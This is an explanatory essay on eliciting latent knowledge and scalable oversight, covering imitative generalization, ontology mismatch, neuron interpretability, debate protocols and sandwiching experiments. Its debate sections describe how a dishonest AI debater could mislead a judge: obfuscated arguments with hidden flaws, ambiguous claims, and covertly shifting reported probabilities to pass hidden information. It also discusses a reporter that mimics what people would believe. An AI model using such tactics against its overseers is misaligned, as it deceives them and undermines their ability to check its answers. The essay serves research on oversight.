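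The method also depends on how the model produces its answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) returns to the coin task and distinguishes between models that sample their answers randomly and models that produce them deterministically. The argument that the chains reveal the prior assumes random sampling. If a model always gives its best estimate, the chain may settle on something other than the prior.

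*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) applies the same method to trust, comparing several families of models with data from earlier games between people. It reports that the priors elicited from the models predicted the models' behaviour better than the human prior did. The human prior still did fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual behaviour, against 0.79 for a prior that treated every level of trustworthiness as equally likely. The models' expectations about trust therefore seem to partly overlap with people's.

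Models also differ from one another. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how many places in the alphabet each string had been shifted to encrypt it. The strings contained no message, so all 26 answers were equally plausible. Each model still favoured some answers, and their preferences differed. Cheng and colleagues did not give people the same task, but three different priors cannot all match the human one. If developers used a language model to judge plausibility, the explanation they got could depend on which model they chose.

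These experiments all measure beliefs about one or two quantities at a time. A model could match people in all of them and still misjudge a thousand related claims taken together. Developers couldn't fix this just by training the model on more human judgments, because people don't know how to judge that many related claims together either.

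## When the best explanation lacks the concepts people ask about

Suppose developers solved these problems, so that people could judge the plausibility of any Z and the search always found the highest-scoring one. Christiano and colleagues argue that imitative generalization could still fail, because the best Z might not contain the concepts people want to ask about. Someone who adopted that Z could forecast the vault's footage very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond is there. This is called an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world.

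### A good forecast without a diamond

In the Bayes net picture, Z is a change to the person's network. It would ideally add variables for how transistors behave and leave the variables for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

But the score includes no separate reward for keeping "diamond". In the worst case, the best network discards all the familiar variables, and it is then unclear how people could label anything except the footage. It might also keep a variable called "diamond" that now stands for something else. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad, or worse if people don't notice.

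The human prior gives some protection, since people may find a description of the world without any objects implausible, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose the unfamiliar network raises the log probability of each frame by only 0.001 on average. Over a million frames the gain is 1,000, so the network would score higher unless people considered it more than about 10⁴³⁴ times less plausible than the alternative.

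Developers could insist that Z keep the familiar concepts, but its forecasts might then be worse than an ordinary predictor's, in which case the method would no longer be competitive. People might need an unfamiliar Z only for narrow subjects such as transistors, and could use their own concepts for everything else. Christiano and colleagues don't assume this, because they want a method that works even if AI systems quickly build broad models of the world that nobody understands.

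### Easy and hard translations

A mismatch does little harm if people can translate between the two sets of concepts. Translating is easy in the earlier example of a predictor that tracks what is at every point in space, because a short program can search those points for the diamond.

If the predictor tracks atoms, the program becomes longer because the program must recognise a diamond as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. If the predictor tracks physical fields, the program must find the atoms before it can recognise the diamond. People could still understand each step. Christiano and colleagues find this kind of mismatch useful to think about but unlikely in practice. If it did occur, they think science might well compete with gradient descent, particularly by tracking how the new structures give rise to the old ones.

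A predictor could also use concepts at a higher level than ours. It might forecast the course of a society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts. Any example small enough to follow is tidier than what they have in mind, but three yes-or-no facts can illustrate part of the problem. People want to know whether the diamond is in the room, whether somebody has tampered with the camera, and whether a guard is at the door. The predictor instead stores the answers to these questions:

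- **A:** Is exactly one of "diamond in the room" and "camera tampered with" true?
- **B:** Is exactly one of "camera tampered with" and "guard at the door" true?
- **C:** Is an odd number of the three facts true?

| Diamond | Tampering | Guard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

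The predictor's three answers contain the same information as the three facts, so they are equally detailed. But the diamond is in the room exactly when B and C have different answers. If all eight combinations of the facts are equally likely, knowing only one of the predictor's answers leaves the chance that the diamond is there at 50%. Christiano and colleagues similarly imagine a translator that detects a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal.

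In a large network, the rule might combine thousands of variables and vary by situation. A model might also mix beliefs about the world with habits of reasoning, or work directly from correlations with no hierarchy.

Christiano and colleagues have no precise definition of a correct translation and cannot show that one always exists. Their intuition is that both networks make good predictions because both correspond to reality. A translation would therefore go from the predictor's variables to reality, and then to the person's variables.

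### Would people recognise the right translation?

People may not need to discover the predictor's model themselves, because they already have it and can study it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the results into video of us walking around and talking. Working out the rules of the simulation ourselves might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. With the code running, we might find out within a few years which parts correspond to people and tables, and the right correspondence might "click into place" once we found it.

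If people could recognise the right correspondence this quickly, developers might be able to turn how people recognise it into a training objective for the reporter, so nobody would have to spend those years on every predictor. Christiano and colleagues don't expect to have time to run the procedure at all, but they want to be convinced that a team of people with AI assistants could run it with enough time.

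It is unclear how the team would know that a correspondence was right. Suppose they find a pattern in the simulation that appears for every video with a diamond in the room and for no video without one. The pattern might represent the diamond, or it might represent whether someone watching the video would believe there is a diamond. People cannot tell which it is from the cases they can label correctly, just as they cannot use those cases to tell the direct translator from the human simulator.

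If the best explanation has no concept of a diamond, a person with AI assistants has a model that predicts very well but still needs a way to use it to answer questions about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues write that they are then effectively "back to square one". The person could label some cases and train a reporter on them, but training might produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the right correspondence between the predictor's model and the human one. It is the special case of ELK in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human model. In 2021 they could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They treat the possibility that a predictor develops its own goals or learning processes as another major difficulty.

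The feeling that an interpretation is right can also be misleading. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis methods found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since several popular methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

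The same could happen in the vault. Suppose a network has a million parts that switch on and off at random, and people have labelled 20 videos by whether the diamond is there. Each part has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 labels, so on average about one part will match by luck. With 40 videos, a lucky match becomes very unlikely. But more labels of this kind wouldn't rule out a part that tracks whether people would believe the diamond is there.

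Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a supposed diamond detector, the obvious alternative is a detector for what people believe. Christiano and colleagues suggest that researchers might tell the two apart by how each connects to the rest of the network. This works best if the concept is in one place. If the translation is more complex than the predictor, a reporter could construct the very structure researchers are looking for. Researchers would then have to choose between interpretations by checking whether they are consistent with one another and whether each uses a concept already in the network or builds it from scratch. Christiano and colleagues say that a full definition of those checks would be a plausible solution to ELK.

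### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The problem would be much smaller if AI systems tended to use our concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts if they learn about the same world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) lists several reasons to believe this. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the things it could refer to. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. Researchers can merge separately trained networks successfully, which suggests that the networks represent the world in similar ways.

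Wentworth and Lorell also prove a condition under which a translation must exist. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose also that Bob's variable accounts for the whole relationship between the observations, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. If Alice's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, it must be a function of Bob's, because both observations contain the information about Alice's variable and Bob's variable accounts for everything they share.

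Temperature is an example. In a gas at an even temperature, any large portion is enough to determine that temperature. Given the temperature, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in a distant portion. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent, and show that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his variable, and Alice's would then be a function of his only if it could be worked out from X₁. Some sets of observations have no natural latent.

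The theorem gives little protection against the most important kind of theft, one hidden from every camera. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are recordings from two cameras in the vault. When both cameras are working, either recording can show whether the diamond is there. After a theft hidden from both cameras, the theorem's condition fails because neither recording can show that the diamond is gone.

The theorem also has an approximate version, but its guarantee is an average. If such thefts are rare, the translation could fail in every undetectable one and still satisfy the guarantee. For example, if one apparent diamond in 10,000 is missing, somebody who has seen a diamond in a recording is left with only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether it is there, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Even an exact guarantee would show only that a translation exists, and the rule for the diamond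 might still be too complicated for anybody to find.

### Neurons with one main job

Research on individual neurons gives more direct evidence about today's models. Neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. In preliminary audits of a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of these sides had one main job and about 7% had two related ones. Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

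Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activations should count. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed step by step. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally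 represented concepts related to the fact. If a vault predictor worked the same way, its knowledge of a theft might be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

These results are evidence against the view that networks are mostly incomprehensible. They are weaker evidence about concepts that people don't have, because a short description can be accurate without being complete. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Another model, given these descriptions, could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, in a test that included random text. But a description such as "faults in electronics" might pass this test even if the neuron responded only to one kind of fault that no engineer had identified.

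In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, but only for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons really have several unrelated meanings.

The number of neurons that people would have to read is another obstacle. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested while increasing the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token, or piece of text, fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

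Attempts to explain whole computations have had more limited success. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, the method captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that language models have a set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. This automatic processing may still use familiar concepts, but asking the model about its thoughts may not reveal them.

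Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers could recognise only some of the computation inside large language models. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts, but might also become harder to understand as they surpassed people. The neuron studies make the first possibility more likely for current language models, but they don't rule out the second. These models learned from human writing, which strongly favours learning human concepts. AlphaZero trained without human games, and researchers found in it both familiar chess concepts and some that grandmasters seldom use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron findings apply to their unpublished designs, and that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in situations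 unlike their training data. A theft that exploits an unknown effect would be such a situation.

However, the vault's owner doesn't need to share all of the predictor's concepts. The predictor might represent the transistor effect in terms that nobody understands and still have an ordinary concept of a diamond. People would only need to find that concept reliably. The neuron studies are most encouraging about everyday concepts like this one. The counterexample applies if the predictor has no such concept, or if people mistake its representation of what they would believe for its representation of the diamond.

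## Judging arguments through debate

Imitative generalization relies on debate, or something like it, to judge how plausible a very long Z is and to work out what Z implies about a particular question x. In both cases, a person has to decide whether a claim is true without following everything that makes it true.

### From a pull request to a version number

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs take opposite sides on a claim and break it into subclaims. They pick a subclaim they disagree about, break that down too, and continue until they disagree about something a person can check.

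*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI has written a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library function, saying that the library doesn't behave that way. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

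This narrowing works because a debater who is wrong about the whole must be wrong about at least one part, and an opponent who knows which part will choose it. The 2018 paper proved that, with perfect play, a judge with little time could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

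Amplification also splits problems this way. As Barnes explained on AXRP, developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, and the person then solves larger problems by passing subtasks to it. The developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, and repeat the process. Each repetition adds a level to the tree of subtasks. In debate, two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's, so they only have to explore the disputed branches.

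In the vault example, one AI might argue that Z implies tampering. It could split this into three subclaims: that repeated access to a memory location can corrupt neighbouring locations, that these actions access one location often enough to do this, and that a neighbouring location holds the camera's picture. If the opponent disputes the first subclaim, a person reads the relevant passage of Z. A debate about the prior would narrow to particular passages in the same way. Even if people could combine judgments about a few passages at a time, as the n-way assumption requires, the debaters would still have to find the right passages to argue about.

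### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They chose judges who did well on a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would need the debaters' help.

The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later adopt whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination. Developers save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit later arguments.

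The researchers had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. Suppose a number with 600 digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 100 ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these 100 subclaims is false, but neither knows which. If the ranges are equally likely to contain the factor, an opponent who must attack one subclaim has a 1% chance of picking the false one. If the debater then splits the chosen range into another 100, the chance of picking correctly both times is 1 in 10,000.

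Barnes and Christiano did not expect a judge to fall for a similar example, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

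A debater defending a wrong answer can choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. In formal logic, a debater defending a false claim F can pick a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise the first is. The debater can split each assertion in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

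An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. If an honest debater gives a correct argument with 100 steps, a dishonest opponent can reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks ten steps and finds nothing wrong learns little, because an argument with one false step would pass this check 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side. They thought this was probably asking too much.

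Amplification has the same weakness. Barnes explained in a comment that someone can split a question into subquestions the helper model doesn't know how to answer, and that the resulting tree of subquestions may be hard to tell from a good one without unpacking all of it.

The trials were informal, and Barnes had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes wrote in a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that it was plausible that the honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

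The problem is most serious for knowledge gained from experience with past problems, which doesn't help a debater find the false step in an unfamiliar argument. Barnes and Christiano hoped that methods such as imitative generalization could cover this kind of knowledge. But people can't use a long Z without debate, so the two methods depend on each other.

### Writing out every step

One way to avoid obfuscation is to forbid claims that the debaters have not fully worked out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one AI writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step.

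An honest opponent can now look for the flaw by going through the steps and predicting what a person would say about each, instead of guessing where it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win with computation that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

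One example is an AI that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but experts can't read a whole contract for every training label. With this protocol, they would read a fixed number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

The AIs still have to write and read everything. In the code-review example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. This gives up the main advantage of splitting claims, that the debaters only had to expand the part they disagreed about. It also limits the method's use for imitative generalization, because if Z contains trillions of words, nobody can write out a complete argument that all of it is plausible. An argument about what Z implies for one question might be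 short enough if it draws on only a few passages.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate still splits an argument into smaller claims, but the opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
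2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these probabilities imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains or loses points according to whether it predicted the direction of the change.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
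6. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 60% probability, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. A prover that said "too low" gains points in proportion to the 30-percentage-point difference, and one that said "too high" loses them. Later rounds count for more than earlier ones, so an estimator can't gain by lying at first and telling the truth at the end.

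In the example with 100 ranges, the estimator can assign a 99% probability to each subclaim and a 100% probability to exactly one of them being false. The prover's conclusion that the number is prime then has a probability of zero. To gain many points, the prover would have to choose the false subclaim, which it can't identify. In 99 cases out of 100 it chooses a true one, for which the estimator's probability is off by only one percentage point.

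Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way people review code. Finding a bug by reading a program is hard, but a reviewer can often see where bugs are likely and ask for tests. The prover then has to provide enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test is conclusive.

They prove two results about the prover's expected score. In the formulas, d sets the number of rounds, and ρ (rho) limits how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its subclaims.

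- **Completeness:** if the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and its argument respects the limit, it can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that keeps its average score to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error term.

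With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover has an expected score of at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that answers only 80% of questions correctly has an expected score of at most about 0.0031 plus the error term. So if the error term is small enough, training that maximises the score favours correct answers. But the soundness result is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the prover is right about any particular theft.

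The estimator in the proof needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each split is small. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁹⁰ for 100, so the debaters would have to divide a 100-part argument over several rounds. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to build the estimator. The construction repeatedly searches for a way the prover could distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth and then corrects them, which requires knowing the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator.

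A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the method assumes two AIs with similar knowledge and abilities. A stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

### Arguments too delicate to accept

Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 independent subclaims are all true. The conclusion has a probability of about 0.37 if each subclaim has a probability of 0.99, and about 0.90 if each has a probability of 0.999. Few people could tell whether a given subclaim has a probability of 0.99 or 0.999, so the argument is too delicate to accept.

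Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer. This must hold even if the errors are related. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If 50 of them, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being among them, and the conclusion is certain to change. Here ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, one randomly placed error is enough. Each subclaim then has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

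Without this condition, an honest prover could lose. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the prover knows it. A dishonest estimator claims that one is false but that it can't tell which, so it gives each a 99% chance of being true. The prover can show only that the estimate for any subclaim it picks is one percentage point too low. The estimator's same reply to the false argument about factors was justified. The protocol can't distinguish the two situations, so it gives the prover little reward in either.

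It therefore rejects a true claim if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable or includes subclaims the prover can't answer. In the comments on the 2025 post, Barnes points out that this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They consider the restriction natural for human judgments, because people should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise ones.

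In the vault, the claim that nobody has tampered with the camera might depend on none of a hundred possible weaknesses having been exploited. That argument is unstable, so the owner might have to reject a safe plan. An argument that Z is plausible because each of its thousands of passages is plausible is unstable in the same way. Debates about what Z implies could work better if many separate passages supported the same answer.

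Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever people can judge enough independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim. The debaters can then rely on majorities, so a few mistakes don't matter. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell. For example, a person might mistake three wordings of the claim that huskies resemble wolves for three independent pieces of evidence.

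The definition of stability has changed since the method first appeared in June 2025. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. The original definition used the probability of each subclaim given others, while the new one uses its overall probability. For example, if exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, each has a 99% overall probability of being true, but its probability is zero given that the other 99 are true.

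Barnes was impressed by the technical work but doesn't think it solves the examples in *Debate update*. The problem there was to tell good arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes would like a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians, for instance, can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about a primality test is correct, but not which range contains a factor.

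### Can better rules rescue delicate arguments?

The three researchers who corrected the theorem then developed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The opponent can object that an argument is too sensitive. If the objection is right, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion.

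One example is a claim that is true if most of 99 research papers support it. If the claim is false but the prover says 66 papers support it, at least 17 of those 66 do not. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If the prover says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. The opponent would object to this argument instead of checking it.

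This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate because they hold for each question separately instead of on average, and because honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. If the prover's answer is wrong, each debate exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of splits. With ρ = 4 and five splits, this is 1 in 1,024, so the developers would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the error. That is a lot of human judgments for one question, but if each split had 99 parts, checking everything could require more than nine billion.

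Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, putting questions to people without relying on any assumptions about how they answer. The opponent and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d questions to find the flaw reliably, even if the opponent is honest. To check delicate arguments with far fewer questions, researchers would have to assume something about human judgment itself, not just improve the rules of debate. Li and colleagues leave open what that assumption might be.

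Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose a method that uses only one AI. They doubt that developers can count on two AIs having equal abilities and one of them being truthful. In their method, the AI has to convince a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly, including the parts that depend on human judgment. This works if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, or if the answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. For example, if at least 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, checking 300 at random would catch a changed result about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make many tasks robust to wrong answers by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Their main method avoids the problem of unequal debaters, but it can't handle delicate arguments, where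 a few wrong answers could change the result.

### Correct verdicts and selective evidence

A debater can also mislead people without lying about the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A prover could establish that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge would reach the right verdict but would also form a view about the cause, which nobody had debated.

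Holland and colleagues study a version of doubly-efficient debate where the prover reports the probability of each step's outcome. The debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. This lets a prover shift every report slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. They prove that small enough shifts barely affect the prover's chance of winning, while the information it can convey grows with the number of steps.

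The signal is weak in this model. The theorem shows that shifts below about 0.04 percentage points are harmless to the prover, so conveying a single yes-or-no fact might take on the order of a million steps. Debaters who write in ordinary language can choose much more freely what to mention and in what order, and the model doesn't measure how much they could achieve with that freedom.

One proposed partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over many steps as well as the error in one step. Averaging over 100 steps makes it possible to detect consistent shifts about ten times smaller, but the judge has to do more work. This limits the particular strategy studied, but it doesn't prevent a debater from choosing evidence selectively. In imitative generalization, a debate could give the right answer about the camera and still leave people with a false impression of how reliable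 the rest of Z is.

### What counts as the right answer

All these theorems about debate represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that receives a question and returns an answer, and they define the oracle's answers as correct. If people believe that a pattern of memory access is harmless, then "harmless" is the right answer in the proof, and an honest debater gives it. At best, debate therefore finds the conclusion that people would reach if they could examine every step of the full argument, and that conclusion still contains their mistakes about individual steps.

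Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their work on doubly-efficient debate that real people judge the disputed steps only during training, while the AIs rely on predictions of what people would say. Once the system is in use, nobody judges the debates, and the developers trust the first AI's answer unless its opponent points out a flaw.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that ELK would remain unsolved even if debate and amplification worked as well as anyone hopes. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to both methods, and thought the most severe were those that would remain in this optimistic case.

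One reason is that debate can only establish claims that have an argument people can follow. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. The vault's predictor may know about the transistor effect in this way. Barnes argued in 2025 that even the improved protocol for recognising obfuscation would not fully solve ELK, because models might know things for which they have no human-understandable argument.

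The other reason is ontology mismatch. Suppose a translator detects the diamond by testing whether two of the predictor's variables are equal. Two AIs could easily settle whether the variables are equal, since a person can compare two numbers. But the AIs might disagree about whether equality means that the diamond is there or that a person watching the footage would think so. The debate would then end with a question the judge can't answer.

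## Experiments on judges weaker than the systems they judge

In the theorems about debate, the right answer is whatever people would say it is. Researchers can apply a stricter standard in experiments by asking questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. They can then measure whether the judge answers correctly more often with help than without it.

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is one way to set up such an experiment. Non-experts work with an AI system that knows more than they do but isn't fully reliable, and researchers compare the non-experts' answers with those of experts. In the vault example, an ordinary guard would judge thefts that an electronics engineer could detect.

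A good test compares the assisted judge with both the unaided judge and the AI alone. Suppose a person working alone is right 55% of the time and the AI is right 75%. If the person copies every answer from the AI, they gain 20 percentage points without understanding anything, and their labels add no information to the AI's answers.

Another common baseline is consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers, which is closer to how people use AI. Whether a method looks useful can depend on the baseline. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that existing debate experiments don't generalize to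 other methods, and propose a common benchmark.

### Quoting what the judge cannot see

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early sandwiching experiment in which people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

But people can achieve this without evaluating anything the assistant says. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the assistant gets 70% of any group of them right. If they answer those 40 themselves and copy the assistant on the other 60, they get about 82 right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs of this strategy. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the assistant.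 The strategy stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows, which is the situation ELK is concerned with.

Early debate experiments mostly used questions about a long story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help human judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired half of New York University's debate team, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage with AI debaters in 2024. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gains in judges' accuracy from training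 models to debate.

Debate helped much less reliably when no information was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found that, in such cases, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The debaters in the story experiments may therefore have helped mainly by finding the right passage. A judge can trust a genuine quotation without understanding the rest of the story, but debaters could not help this way in the vault example because the predictor has no text to quote.

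### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model acted as critic and either agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic.

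The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all of which a computer can mark. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. For each kind of solution, correct and incorrect, they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and then averaged the two values. This penalises a judge who simply approves everything. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60% of the time, but F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, for an average of only 0.375.

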